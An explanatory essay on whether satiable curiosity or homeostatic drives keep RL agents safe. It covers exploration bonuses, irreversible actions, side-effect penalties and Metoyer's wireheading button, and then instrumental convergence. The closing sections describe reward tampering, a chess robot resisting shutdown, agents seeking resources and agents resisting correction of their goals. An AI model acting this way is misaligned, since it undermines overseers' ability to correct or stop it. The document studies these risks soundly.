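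The agents in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* played Montezuma's Revenge, a game of locked doors, keys and deadly obstacles. Their designers let curiosity rewards continue past the end of a game. They give the example of a player called Alice, who is attempting a tricky move to reach what may be a secret room. If Alice treated a game over as the end of all reward, she might be too cautious to try, even though she would lose only the time it takes to replay the familiar part. Agents motivated only by curiosity found more rooms when a game over did not cut off their rewards. The best agent that also received game points often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

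The bonus often rose sharply at dangerous moments. In a record of one game, many of the peaks came when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy. The researchers also noticed that once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often returned to dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stepped between laser gates, and got on and off bridges that disappear. They suggest that such states are hard to reach and so stay rare in the agent's experience.

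This behaviour was observed by watching the agent, and the explanation for it is a conjecture. It fits the argument for concern in one respect, since it began when safer rewards had run out. But the agent went back to the same skull instead of escalating, much as an agent without boredom fixates on a few outcomes. It also didn't seem to be seeking death, but staying near danger is risky even for an agent that avoids death. If each jump over the skull carried a 1% risk of dying, the agent would have a 95% chance of dying within 300 jumps.

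The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once, so using one is irreversible until the game restarts. To reach the final room, the player has to leave two easier doors shut and save keys for the last two. A curiosity-driven agent rarely did this, because opening the early doors earned points immediately and its curiosity bonus gave it too little incentive to wait. The agent seems to have been indifferent to losing a key, rather than seeking or avoiding irreversible actions.

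### A one-way door

An invented example shows how satiation changes the timing of an irreversible act. Suppose an agent can visit one new state per step, each state gives a reward of 1 on the first visit only, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. There are 10 new states on the agent's side of a one-way door and 100 behind it. In another version, the door is replaced by an act that gives a reward of 1 and then ends everything.

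| Plan | 100 new states behind a one-way door | An act worth 1 that ends everything |
|---|---|---|
| Never do it | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Do it at once | 63.4 | 1 |
| Use up this side first | 66.9 | 10.5 |

In both versions, the best plan is to collect all the reward available before the irreversible action and then take that action. An agent that took it immediately would score about 9.5 points less. Satiation delays the action only until the familiar states stop giving reward, which takes ten steps. After that, the agent loses nothing by taking it.

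A small continuing reward can prevent this. Delaying the final act by one step reduces its value from 1 to 0.99, so the agent will keep waiting as long as each step on this side gives it more than 0.01. If the bonus is 1/√n, the reward from ten states stays above that level until the agent has visited each state 10,000 times, which takes 100,000 steps. A bonus that never fell below 0.01 would prevent the act permanently. The same reward would not keep the agent from going through the door if there were 100 new states beyond it, because the agent would then need more than 0.63 per step to stay.

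*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) contains a related proof about a toy task in which the agent has to repeat a dictated sequence and its first mistake ends the episode. A bonus that is never negative can only add up as the episode continues, so it gives a sufficiently patient agent no reason to make a mistake on purpose. As a small exception, if the bonus also rewards the observation the agent arrives at, a mistake can earn one extra first-visit reward, like the final act in the example. In the experiments, the effect of the bonus was at most 0.08 in either direction.

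When every option is irreversible, a curiosity reward can favour the one that teaches the agent less. Viteri and colleagues invented an alarm machine that requires a permanent choice between inspection, which shows whether the alarm will ever ring, and an entertaining display. They prove that an agent rewarded for rarely seen observations always chooses the display if it plans 64 or more steps ahead, because the display shows a greater variety of symbols. So does an agent rewarded for empowerment, which measures how much its actions can influence what it observes later. Although empowerment rewards keeping options open, which could discourage irreversible acts, this agent keeps its control over the display and permanently loses the chance to learn whether the alarm will ever ring.

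### Bonuses that do not fade

Some designers have deliberately stopped curiosity from fading during training. Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, reward an agent for changing its surroundings:

bonus = size of the change ÷ √(visits to the new state in this episode)

The size of the change is the distance between the features of the states before and after the action. A network learns these features by working out which action the agent took, so they mostly leave out things the agent cannot influence. After training in mazes, the average bonuses for three kinds of action were:

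| Type of bonus | Opening a door | Moving forward | Turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIDE | 0.0490 | 0.0181 | 0.0071 |
| Random network distillation | 0.0032 | 0.0026 | 0.0031 |
| Prediction error | 0.0055 | 0.0056 | 0.0052 |

RIDE's bonus for opening a door was about seven times its bonus for turning, while the other bonuses differed little between actions. As a result, the RIDE agent explored more. In ten-room mazes with a different layout in every episode and no task reward, it explored all the rooms, while none of the other agents got beyond the fourth.

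RIDE measures how big a change is but not whether the agent can undo it. Its visit count also makes undoing a change less rewarding. An agent that opens a door gets the full bonus, but the bonus for closing it again is divided by √2 because the agent has already visited that state. Opening a door is harmless, but smashing a vase could also be a large and controllable change. Raileanu and Rocktäschel suggest that future methods should distinguish desirable from undesirable impact.

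*Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) keeps the curiosity bonus from fading permanently by clearing part of the agent's memory at the start of each episode. The agent gets a bonus of roughly 1/√n for its nth visit to a state within an episode. A second factor, based on random network distillation, multiplies this bonus by between 1 and 5, with higher values for things that are new over the agent's whole life. Because the factor never falls below 1, even a state the agent has seen thousands of times earns the full basic bonus on its first visit in each new episode.

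Renewed novelty rewarded the agents for staying alive. In one test, an agent motivated only by curiosity explored a maze in which touching a wall ended the episode. It learned to avoid the walls and search the corridors systematically, because ending the episode early would have cut off later bonuses. Two less successful versions also avoided the walls, but they only moved back and forth between two positions, because the walls changed colour at random and every image looked new.

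This protection works only if the agent places no value on what happens after the episode. Otherwise, it could touch a wall to get a new maze and an empty memory. "Exploration by Random Network Distillation" describes a similar problem with game points. An agent that valued points beyond a game over could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose, and repeat this forever. The method therefore lets only the curiosity rewards continue past a game over.

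Renewed novelty also did not make agents avoid irreversible actions within a game. The Never Give Up system trains a range of policies at once, from one that maximizes only points to one that is strongly curious. In Montezuma's Revenge, the curious policy scored higher. Scoring more than about 16,000 points requires reaching the second level, which takes many steps with no immediate benefit, some of them irreversible. The curious policy took irreversible steps that helped it progress.

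In Pitfall!, another game full of hazards, the agent averaged 15,200 points without the lifelong factor and 9,400 with it. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suggest that the factor may have attracted the agent to danger, as the skulls did in Montezuma's Revenge. This evidence is weak because they also offer two other explanations, and each average comes from only three runs that varied widely.

### An agent that never stops checking

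All these agents could start again after a fatal mistake. Much of reinforcement learning theory similarly assumes ergodicity, meaning that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Cohen and colleagues proved their theorem about destroyed or incapacitated agents for worlds that do not restart and may contain traps. They assume that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, meaning that it eventually does as well as it still can in any world a program could simulate. They also assume that nothing the agent could do in the real world brings nearly maximal reward forever, which they call the No Heaven Assumption.

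It follows that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event remains accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable situation in which a fixed, finite plan would cause the event with at least some minimum probability. Because the agent never stops trying every plan, an event that remains accessible eventually happens.

Suppose one of these plans has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent each time it is tried. The agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. It can avoid eventual destruction only if the plan stops being available. Cohen and colleagues compare this form of incapacitation to a mental hospital taking away patients' pens because people can hurt themselves with them.

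The theorem applies equally to events other than the agent's own destruction, such as a fire in somebody else's house. Another version covers agents whose performance only has to approach the best possible on average. For them, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible on a regular basis.

We can infer little from the theorem about how a trained game-playing agent will behave, because nobody has proved that such agents would eventually perform optimally in every possible world. The theorem is more useful as a warning about what designers should ask for. It doesn't apply to an agent that truly stops exploring, but such an agent is no longer guaranteed to eventually find the best behaviour. Cohen and colleagues think giving up that guarantee can be reasonable. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested the idea, so he had to accept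 never knowing.

### Keeping a way back

One proposed remedy is to keep the novelty bonus from changing what the agent finally learns to do. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an uncorrected bonus can make an agent prefer novelty to finishing its task, and describes methods that rewrite the bonus so that the best policy for the task remains the best. These methods do not necessarily prevent side effects. If the task reward does not penalize breaking a vase, the corrected agent can still break one. The guarantee also applies only to the best policy, so accidents may still happen while the agent is learning.

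Cohen and colleagues propose a theoretical agent, Mentee, that explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. Like BoMAI, it does this less often as it has less left to learn. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as its mentor, provided its planning horizon does not keep growing.

The mentor must be trusted not to do anything disastrous but need not be an expert. Relying on a mentor has an advantage over asking a person to veto dangerous actions. A person might not recognise a long, unfamiliar sequence of actions as dangerous, but would probably never carry it out because it is unfamiliar. However, Mentee may never discover anything much better than what its mentor does.

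An agent can also try to estimate whether it can undo an action. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes a method that trains a network on pairs of states from the agent's experience to predict whether a change from the first state to the second is more likely than the reverse. Intact vases turn into broken ones much more often than the reverse, so the network should learn that breaking a vase is hard to undo. The paper's own method, PAINT, uses a similar network to check whether the agent is already in an irreversible state and needs help. Because this check detects the state after the agent has entered it, a person can free a robot stuck in a corner but can't prevent a vase from being broken.

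*Learning to Undo* (2025) points out that the earlier method considers only a fixed period of time, so it can miss a way back that takes longer. The method also applies a single threshold to every situation, which designers have to adjust for each new environment. The paper replaces the trained network with a running estimate from experience, which designers can set to look further ahead, and adds an explicit way to roll back mistakes. But this estimate needs examples, so an agent that has never seen a vase break, and has no data from others, has little basis for knowing that it should be careful. Researchers are still developing tests for such methods. One is *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark with a reversibility scale for agents that must learn without anyone resetting their surroundings.

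Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward:

total reward = task reward − β × deviation from a baseline

The factor β sets how heavily the method penalizes side effects. It uses a penalty instead of a ban because some tasks require irreversible acts, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. An agent crossing a room, however, can usually avoid breaking a vase.

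Choosing the baseline is difficult. If the agent compares the world with its starting state, it has a reason to prevent every irreversible change, including a customer eating sushi from a conveyor belt. If it compares the world with what would have happened had it never acted, it may undo its own good work. For example, an agent rewarded for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks can collect the reward, then put the vase back to avoid further penalties, since the vase would have broken had it done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing for that one step, then look ahead for delayed effects.

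A side-effect penalty also needs a measure of deviation from the baseline. If the agent is penalised only for making the baseline unreachable, it gets the maximum penalty for breaking one vase and no further penalty for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead measures the average loss of reachability over all states. If reachability is binary, this is the fraction of states the agent can no longer reach.

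With three vases, for example, there are eight combinations of broken and intact vases. At first the agent can bring about all eight. After it breaks one vase, it can bring about only four, so the penalty is 4/8 = 0.5. If it breaks all three, only one combination is left and the penalty is 7/8 ≈ 0.88.

This measure and the step-by-step baseline together avoided all of these problems in small simulated worlds, while simpler combinations did not. Krakovna and colleagues call this a bare minimum, since there may be other bad incentives they did not consider. The measure requires the agent to consider every possible state, which is feasible in a small grid but not in a city.

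In the two invented cases, relative reachability works well against the final act but badly against the one-way door. Ending everything puts the ten familiar states out of reach and leaves only the end itself, so the penalty is 10/11 = 0.91, and any β above 1.1 makes the weighted penalty larger than the bonus of 1. Going through the door also puts the ten familiar states out of reach, but the agent can still reach the 100 new ones, so the penalty is only 10/110 = 0.09. Once the agent has used up the novelty on the near side, crossing is worth 63.4, so β would have to be about 700 to stop it. A β that large could also stop the agent from taking useful irreversible actions, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette.

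The measure gives every state the same weight, so the penalty would be no larger if the ten lost states were the only ones in which someone's house was still standing. Krakovna and colleagues discuss a related measure, attainable utility, which is based on how well the agent could still pursue a range of goals. It accounts for more than reachability, but its usefulness depends on which goals the designer includes.

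### Novelty bonuses for language models

Since 2025, researchers have added similar bonuses to language model training, usually to make a model try different ways of solving a problem. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) adds a curiosity reward because a model's answers may become more alike as training continues. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists many such methods, including one that uses random network distillation.

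*CDE* (2025) rewards a model for answers to which it assigned a low probability. The bonus for an answer falls as the model learns to give it more often, which is another case of local satiation. But a reward for improbability favours extremes more directly than the bonuses for game-playing agents do. If the reward is log₂(1/p), a word with a probability of 1/2 gives 1 bit, while a one-in-a-million word gives about 20.

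Some training methods limit this effect. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* adds a penalty that keeps a few extremely unlikely words from dominating the reward. *CDE* limits the curiosity bonus to a fraction of the task reward, so an answer with a task reward of 0 gets no bonus, however unusual it is. *Count Counts* (2025) gives the model an exploration budget, because bonuses at every step could encourage aimless exploration.

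*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives an answer a larger bonus if the model's internal representation of it differs from those of other answers to the same question in the same batch. The comparison starts afresh with each batch, much as the Never Give Up agent starts each episode with an empty memory. The method also rescales the bonuses to a standard spread, so raw bonuses of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, just as raw bonuses of 1, 2 and 3 do. The drive therefore does not fade when all the answers have become similar, because the most unusual one keeps its advantage.

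The method keeps the drive weak by multiplying the rescaled bonus by 0.1. An answer two standard deviations more unusual than average gains only 0.2, so the model has no reason to give up more than 0.2 in task reward for novelty. The small multiplier does not limit harm that the task reward leaves out.

Such harm is unlikely when the model only writes answers for grading. A strange proof has no lasting effect, and the model starts again with the next question, just as an Atari agent starts a new game after dying. These training methods therefore provide little evidence about how a model would treat irreversible actions if it could delete files or send messages. The same bonuses could reward an unusual command whether or not anyone could undo it.

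## Does a need that can be filled keep an artificial agent within bounds?

Exploration bonuses fade as each thing becomes familiar, but new things usually revive the agent's curiosity. A designer who wants the whole drive to subside can model it on hunger, as a need that grows over time and shrinks when the agent acts to satisfy it. The agent then receives a reward for reducing the need, called a homeostatic reward.

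### Reward for relief

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, adapts a definition of this reward that Keramati and Gutkin published in 2014. Metoyer's agent has three needs: to see new things, to pick up objects and to open doors. Each lies between 0, fully satisfied, and 1, as strong as it can get. Together they make up the drive:

drive = (need to explore)² + (need to grasp)² + (need to open)²

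reward = drive before the step − drive after the step

Each of the three needs starts at 0.5, so the drive starts at 0.75. Picking up a key removes the need to grasp and earns a reward of 0.25. A new view lowers the need to explore by only 0.1, which earns 0.09 at first. Every need also grows a little at each step, and the agent loses reward for this growth, so doing nothing makes it worse off. If it ignored its needs until all three reached their maximum, the drive would be 3 and its total reward would be 0.75 − 3 = −2.25.

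The agent's maximum total reward stays the same however many times the needs refill. Over a whole episode, the intermediate values of the drive cancel out, as they do in a reward for learning progress, leaving a total of D₀ − Dₜ, where D₀ is the drive at the start and Dₜ is the drive at the end. The drive is never negative, so the total cannot exceed D₀, which is 0.75 here.

Metoyer proves that the limit holds for any discount factor, even though discounting makes relief now count for more than regrowth later. Suppose that relieving a need earns 1 point, that the agent loses 1 point when the need returns in full one step later, and that γ is 0.99. An agent that keeps relieving the need earns 1 − 0.99 + 0.98 − 0.97 + …, or about 0.50, while one that relieves it once and keeps it low earns the full 1. But the limit applies to each episode separately, because the needs go back to 0.5 at the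 start of the next one and the agent loses no reward for that.

### The case for bounded needs

*From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) argues that bounded objectives lower the stakes for an agent and so reduce its incentive to take extreme actions.

The needs Pihlakas has in mind have a healthy range, and too much is as bad as too little. Suppose an agent's food level is 3 units below its target, and its drive is the square of the distance from the target. Eating 3 units lowers the drive from 9 to 0, which earns the agent 9 points. Eating 6 units puts it 3 above the target, where the drive is 9 again, so it earns nothing overall. Metoyer's needs carry no such penalty for excess, because once they are at 0, any further relief is only wasted.

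The argument is sound as far as incentives go, provided that extreme acts carry some penalty for the agent. An agent with a drive of 0.75 has no reason to do anything that carries a penalty above 0.75, however much novelty it would bring.

Pihlakas built a set of grid worlds to test whether agents can learn such objectives. The agents move around a 5-by-5 grid for 400 steps. The table gives average scores for random behaviour, simple rules Pihlakas wrote by hand, nine versions of agents trained with standard learning algorithms, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model that is now well out of date.

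| Objective | Random | Hand-written rules | Trained agents | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat as much as possible | 0.85 | 19.90 | 0.50 to 19.88 | 19.95 |
| Keep food within a range | −90.75 | 8.20 | −92.35 to −90.68 | −92.75 |
| Keep food and drink within a range | −181.76 | 16.12 | −184.61 to −182.10 | −185.50 |
| The same, and collect gold | −177.25 | 16.73 | −183.50 to −174.82 | −169.05 |

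Some of the trained agents were almost perfect at eating without limit, but none did noticeably better than chance at eating the right amount. Even when the layout stayed the same in every episode, the best of them scored only −72.91. The averages combine penalties for eating too little and too much, so they don't show which mistake the agents made. GPT-4o-mini had only one run per objective.

So a bounded objective can't be relied on to restrain an agent that fails to learn it. The experiments also don't test the main claim, because Pihlakas did not give agents with bounded and unbounded objectives the same chance to do something extreme. Two of the grid worlds contain harmful tiles or wandering predators, but the agents in them gain from food without limit.

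### A button that satisfies every need

Metoyer tested whether limiting a reward's total keeps an agent from exploiting it. In the main task, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It earns up to 1 point for reaching the goal, depending on how soon it gets there, plus the homeostatic reward. The agent learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves behaviour in small steps. One of its seven actions normally does nothing. In half the runs, Metoyer turned this action into a button that sets all three needs to zero.

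The agent learned the task in 71 of 80 runs without the button and in 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, which involved a key, a locked door and a ball, it succeeded in 20 of 20 runs without the button and in none of 20 with it.

Tampering with one's own reward signal, known as wireheading, usually earns an agent more reward, but here it was worth less than reaching the goal. An agent that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75. Metoyer worked out good solutions for 200 layouts of the main task, and the best solution for each layout earned at least 1.46. These solutions included one or two presses of the button, so an ideal agent would have used it and still finished the task.

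The trained agents behaved almost at random. They picked up the key in 73% to 92% of episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%, and their episodes usually ran nearly to the time limit. They pressed the button on 6% to 27% of steps, depending on the settings, while an agent choosing at random would press it on 14%. When Metoyer replayed the agents afterwards, they received 93% to 96% of the maximum reward available from the needs.

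That was so easy because an agent that presses the button about once every seven steps, as a random one does, gives its needs little time to grow. If each need grows by 1/160 per step, it reaches about 0.04 between presses. Picking up the key then earns about 0.002 in relief, where it would have earned 0.25 at the start. Pressing the button therefore removes most of the reward that would have led the agent to the key and the door.

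That explains why the homeostatic reward stopped helping, but not why it did harm. With the task reward alone, the agent succeeded in 11 of 20 runs, far more often than with a free button:

| Reward | Runs solved, of 20 | Average success during training |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 11 | 44% |
| Task and needs, no button | 20 | 90% |
| Task and needs, free button | 1 | 4% |
| Button costs 0.01 per press | 3 | 15% |
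| Button costs 0.1 per press | 20 | 60% |
| Button costs 1 per press | 20 | 82% |

Metoyer suggests that the frequent small rewards for pressing drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal, but has not tested this. The logs are consistent with the agents never having learned the task. Of the 77 runs in which an agent reached the goal and later failed, only 7 showed signs that the agent had partly learned the task before losing it.

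A penalty of 0.1 per press was enough to get the agent doing the task again, though it learned more slowly than it did without a button. Metoyer had predicted that this penalty would be too low. The result supports the hopeful argument's assumption that penalties restrain an agent with little to gain, but designers can only penalize shortcuts they know about.

These results come from a preprint by a single author, who used two small grid worlds and one learning algorithm with nearly the same settings throughout. A different value for the setting that controls how random the agent's behaviour stays during training might have prevented the failure. Metoyer wrote down predictions before each of the four main rounds of experiments and reports that 9 of 23 hypotheses failed, which makes selective reporting less likely. But outsiders can't verify when the predictions were written.

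The closest parallel Metoyer cites is a 2026 study by Çağatan and Zhao, in which language-model agents in text versions of small grid worlds settled into rewarding habits before they found safer ones. In one of those tasks, though, the shortcut did earn more reward than the safer behavior.

### Satisfied without exploring

Metoyer's agents wandered in front of a door they rarely opened, and a button satisfied their need for new views even though it showed them nothing new. This behavior fits neither the hopeful argument, that a satisfied agent comes to rest, nor the worried one, that a bored agent escalates its search for novelty.

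An agent in this state has little reason to seek drastic novelty. The average drive in the replays was between 0.02 and 0.04, and the reward for relieving a drive can never exceed the drive that is left, so the novelty of a new room would have given the agent almost no reward. The agent would also be a poor explorer, but anyone who judged it by how satisfied its needs were would think it was doing well.

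The safety of this outcome depends on what the agent has to do to reach it. Metoyer's button was harmless and always within reach. Outside a grid world, an agent might have to disable a sensor or rewrite part of its own software to get the same effect, and either could be hard to undo. Such tampering would be drastic even though the agent was not seeking anything new.

### Compulsive repetition

The agent could also get stuck when there was no button. In some runs of the main task, it kept picking up and dropping the key until time ran out. Faster-growing needs made this more common, from none of 20 runs when the needs grew by 1/160 per step to 9 of 20 at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. This loop accounted for all nine failures among the 80 runs without a button.

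This repetition brought no net relief either. Handling the key relieves one need while the other two rise to their maximum. With two needs at their maximum, the drive is at least 2, so the total relief is at most 0.75 − 2 = −1.25. In the runs with the fastest growth, Metoyer recorded averages between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode.

In the second task, the agent also repeated itself early in training, picking up the key as many as 28 times per episode in a typical run with the fastest growth. It then stopped doing this and solved the task every time. The second task was easier, so the agent may have found the goal before the repetition became established. But when Metoyer started agents near the goal early in their training on the main task, 10 of 20 still became repeaters, compared with 9 of 20 without this help.

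The repetition also depended on a setting that rescales the learning signal within each batch of experience. With the rescaling turned off, no agent with homeostatic needs got stuck repeating actions. Metoyer used the same setting to test an ordinary bonus that gave a fixed amount for every pick-up or door movement, with no limit on the total. All 20 agents with this bonus became repeaters, with about 297 pick-ups and 77 points of bonus per episode. This comparison is the preprint's best evidence that a limit on the total can keep an agent from excess, although it comes from one task and one setting.

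### A need to explore

The needs to grasp and to open gave the agent strong hints about how to solve the task, so Metoyer also tested the need to explore without them. Seeing new views relieved this need. A comparison agent received a novelty bonus of 1/√n the nth time it saw the same view within an episode. The agent with the novelty bonus succeeded in 17 of 20 runs. The agent with the fillable need succeeded in 11 of 20 when the need grew by 1/640 per step, and in none when it grew four times as fast.

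One likely reason is that the need is satisfied too soon. Five new views in quick succession reduce it from 0.5 to about 0, and another new view then brings almost no reward until the need has grown again. The novelty bonus, by contrast, rewards every new view in full. If this explanation is right, satiability keeps the drive within bounds but also makes it a weaker motive to explore.

But the comparison has a flaw. To make the rewards comparable for an agent acting at random, Metoyer gave the fast-growing need six times the weight of the slow one. Filling the fast-growing need could then earn up to 1.84 points per episode, more than the task itself. The worse result for that need may come partly from its weight.

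Refilling also did little to speed up learning, although Metoyer had expected growing needs to work like a deadline. Agents whose three needs never refilled learned the task about as fast as agents whose needs did. The benefit seems to have come from the one-time rewards for picking up the key and opening the door.

### Boredom that only learning relieves

Yu and colleagues designed agents that had no button to press and earned reward only by learning. Each agent was placed in a simulated landscape where one spot pulled it in and others pushed it away, so it had to make an effort to see the whole landscape. After 30,000 steps and some further training on what the agents had seen, the researchers tested how well they could predict movement anywhere in the landscape.

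Over 128 runs of each design, the agents with boredom averaged 1.24% error. Agents rewarded simply for reducing their prediction errors averaged 1.29%, and agents that moved at random averaged 22%, largely because they got stuck at the spot that pulled them in. The bored agents' advantage over the other curious agents was statistically clear but very small.

Another comparison makes it doubtful that boredom guided the agents much. Yu and colleagues recorded the rewards that the bored agents received at each moment, then gave them at random to other agents at the same moment, regardless of what those agents had just done. These agents could not plan ahead either, and their error was still only 1.30%. So bored agents could still explore thoroughly, but most of the improvement over random movement didn't depend on rewarding the agent for its own learning.

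### Curiosity about one question

Ady and colleagues propose to limit each pursuit instead of the total reward, so that the agent stops being curious about a question once it has the answer. They object that an ordinary curiosity reward encourages the agent to return to where it got the reward.

Their agent in the 11 by 11 grid does this with two sets of values. The temporary set is zero at the target and negative everywhere else, so it leads the agent straight to the target, and it disappears on arrival. The lasting set records which squares are worth visiting in general. After each step, the agent adjusts the lasting value of the square it has just left in proportion to

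reward + γ × lasting value of the next square − (lasting value of this square + temporary value of this square)

The grid never gives any reward. Suppose that no square has any lasting value yet and that the temporary value of the square where the question arose is −3. The formula gives 0 + 0 − (0 − 3) = 3, so the agent comes to value that square. At the target, the temporary value is 0, and the formula gives 0. The agent can therefore come to value questions more while losing all interest in each answer.

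Such an agent has no need it could keep topping up, but it might still find a shortcut. The square where the question arises gains value when the agent leaves it, before it has found anything out. If the agent could erase a question without answering it, it could return immediately for another and value that square more each time. Ady and colleagues did not give their agent this option.

The design also does not keep the agent away from drastic acts. If the answer lay behind a door that locks permanently, the temporary values would lead the agent through it by the shortest route. In the grid, the researchers chose the possible targets, and the agent could always return to where it had been. An agent that generated its own questions would need some other way to tell which were safe to answer.

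## Does satiation weaken the argument that agents will seek ever more resources?

The agents in these grid worlds could not accumulate much. Metoyer's agent could carry a key, but it lost the key when the episode ended. A more capable agent could acquire things that last, such as computers, energy and money. It would have a reason to acquire them if they helped with its goal, even if it did not crave them. Some of the best-known arguments about the dangers of AI start from this point. They usually assume goals that can never be satisfied, which leaves open whether they also work for goals that can be.

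### The argument

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless someone explicitly counteracts these tendencies. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of a 2008 talk, he used the example of a robot that wants only to play chess. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so it will try to stop anyone from switching it off. It can also pursue chess better with more space, time, matter and energy, and nothing in its goal makes it care whom it hurts to get them.

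The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis. Some things improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to seek them. Such things are instrumental goals, and Bostrom's examples include survival, better technology and resources. For resources, the argument runs:

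1. An agent can achieve most goals better with more resources.
2. A capable agent recognises this.
3. Nothing in the agent's goals gives it a reason to stop.
4. So the agent will keep acquiring resources.

Omohundro calls the tendency to seek resources a "drive", but it differs from a curiosity drive. Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests a psychological tug. We wouldn't normally say that people have a drive to file their tax returns, though doing so helps them with many of their goals. An agent might get its fill of novelty, but it loses interest in resources only when more of them would no longer help with anything it wants. Satiation can therefore weaken the argument only by changing the goals that the resources serve.

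Bostrom rejects the idea that a superintelligent machine without rivals would stop at some modest level of resources, perhaps enough to run its own mind. He grants that people often acquire far more than they need to live, and that much of this is for status, which a machine might not care about. But a machine could use extra resources to think faster, run for longer, or build backups and defences. Advanced technology would also let it expand with little effort. One successful self-copying space probe would be enough to gradually settle much of the universe, so expanding could be worthwhile even if the new resources added little value.

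He also describes cases where expansion is not worthwhile. An agent may lack the technology to acquire resources easily, or its competitors may already have taken them. The conclusion therefore depends on how hard resources are to acquire as well as how much the agent would benefit from them. Satiation matters mainly because it reduces that benefit.

### More territory and refilling needs

Local satiation doesn't weaken the argument. As the comparison of four exploration bonuses showed, an agent that tires quickly of each place can gain the most, relative to what it already has, from a much larger territory. It needs fuel to reach that territory, sensors to observe it and perhaps computers to interpret what it finds.

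A satiable drive limits how fast the agent seeks novelty. Suppose an agent wants five new things a day and uses one unit of energy to find each. It needs five units a day in both its first year and its hundredth. An insatiable agent that doubles its energy supply every ten years will have 1,024 times its original supply after a century.

But a steady appetite for novelty can require growing resources. If the agent uses up whatever is nearby, it has to go further or build better instruments to find anything new. If it wants five new things a day, and each takes one unit of energy at first but 5% more every year, it will need about 660 units a day after a century.

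The agent may also prepare for the day when its need returns, though discounting limits how much it stores in advance. With γ = 0.999 per day, a reward 10,000 days away is worth only 0.0045% as much as the same reward today, so the agent has little reason to give up reward for it now. It can still acquire more when the time comes. Bostrom points out that discounting reduces the present value of a future expedition's losses as well as its gains. An expedition that loses 1 unit of reward at the start and gains 2 units ten days later is worth making whether it starts tomorrow or in a million years.

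An agent that could satisfy its own needs, like Metoyer's agents with their button, would have no use for new territory. If it planned ahead, though, it would have a reason to keep the button working and itself switched on. Omohundro describes a similar shortcut, in which a chess robot whose goal is to maximize an internal count of its wins could increase the count without playing. More memory would always help that robot because the count can always go higher, whereas a need that can't fall below zero requires only enough resources to keep it there.

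### Paying for certainty

A bound on total reward is the most direct challenge to the third premise. Once an agent has received almost all the reward its curiosity can ever give, gaining another planet would add almost nothing. Bostrom objects that an agent with a limited goal can still use unlimited resources to make sure it has achieved that goal. He imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could check that there are 32 and that each meets the specifications, then check again and acquire more resources for further checks.

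Suppose success is worth 1 and the agent is 99% sure it has succeeded. If each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, the first adds 0.009 to the expected value, the second adds 0.0009 and the third adds 0.00009. All the checks together cannot add more than 0.01, and if each check also subtracts 0.001, the agent will stop after the first.

Satiation also limits how much an agent gains from protecting itself. Suppose a curious agent has only 2 points left to gain and faces a 10% chance of someone switching it off before it gets them. Complete protection is worth at most 0.2 points to it. If it had 10,000 points left to gain, the same protection would be worth up to 1,000. The agent with 2 points left would still take protection if it didn't have to give up anything, but it would give up 5,000 times fewer points for it than the agent with 10,000 left.

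Bostrom's objection applies only if checking again has no relevant downside for the agent and the agent has no better alternative. Designers could therefore try to penalize the agent for the resources it uses. This would stop the endless checking only if the penalty covered every resource the agent could reach. If the agent were penalized for using its own electricity but not anyone else's, it would have a reason to use someone else's. Designers could also give the agent another goal, so that a hundredth check would compete with something more useful.

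Another reply is to build an agent that doesn't maximise. A satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough, such as one with a 99% chance of success, so it could make the 32 paperclips, count them once and stop. Bostrom's example is about an agent that maximises expected utility (the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes), so it does not refute this reply.

The weakness of satisficing is that many other plans are also good enough. Covering a continent with measuring equipment would also give at least a 99% chance of success, as would building a second machine that maximises. Omohundro similarly argues that systems designed to be averse to modifying themselves might build other agents to do what they cannot. Whether a satisficer chooses an extravagant plan depends largely on how it searches. If it considers simple plans first and takes the first acceptable one, it may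 never consider covering a continent. If it picks at random from all acceptable plans, it might well choose an extravagant one.

Instrumental convergence can also help keep an agent's drives satiable. Omohundro and Bostrom both expect capable agents to protect their final goals from change, because an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. An insatiable drive would not serve a bounded goal, so an agent with such a goal has little reason to give itself one. The same reasoning would lead it to resist people who had set the wrong limit and wanted to correct it.

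### Agents that are cheap to satisfy

The case for satiation is stronger when the agent must choose between cooperating with people and fighting them. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, proposes that the likelihood of aggression depends mainly on how much utility the agent expects from cooperation compared with successful and failed aggression. He suggests that if people can't build reliably safe AI systems, they might still reduce the risk by building systems whose demand for resources is easy to satisfy.

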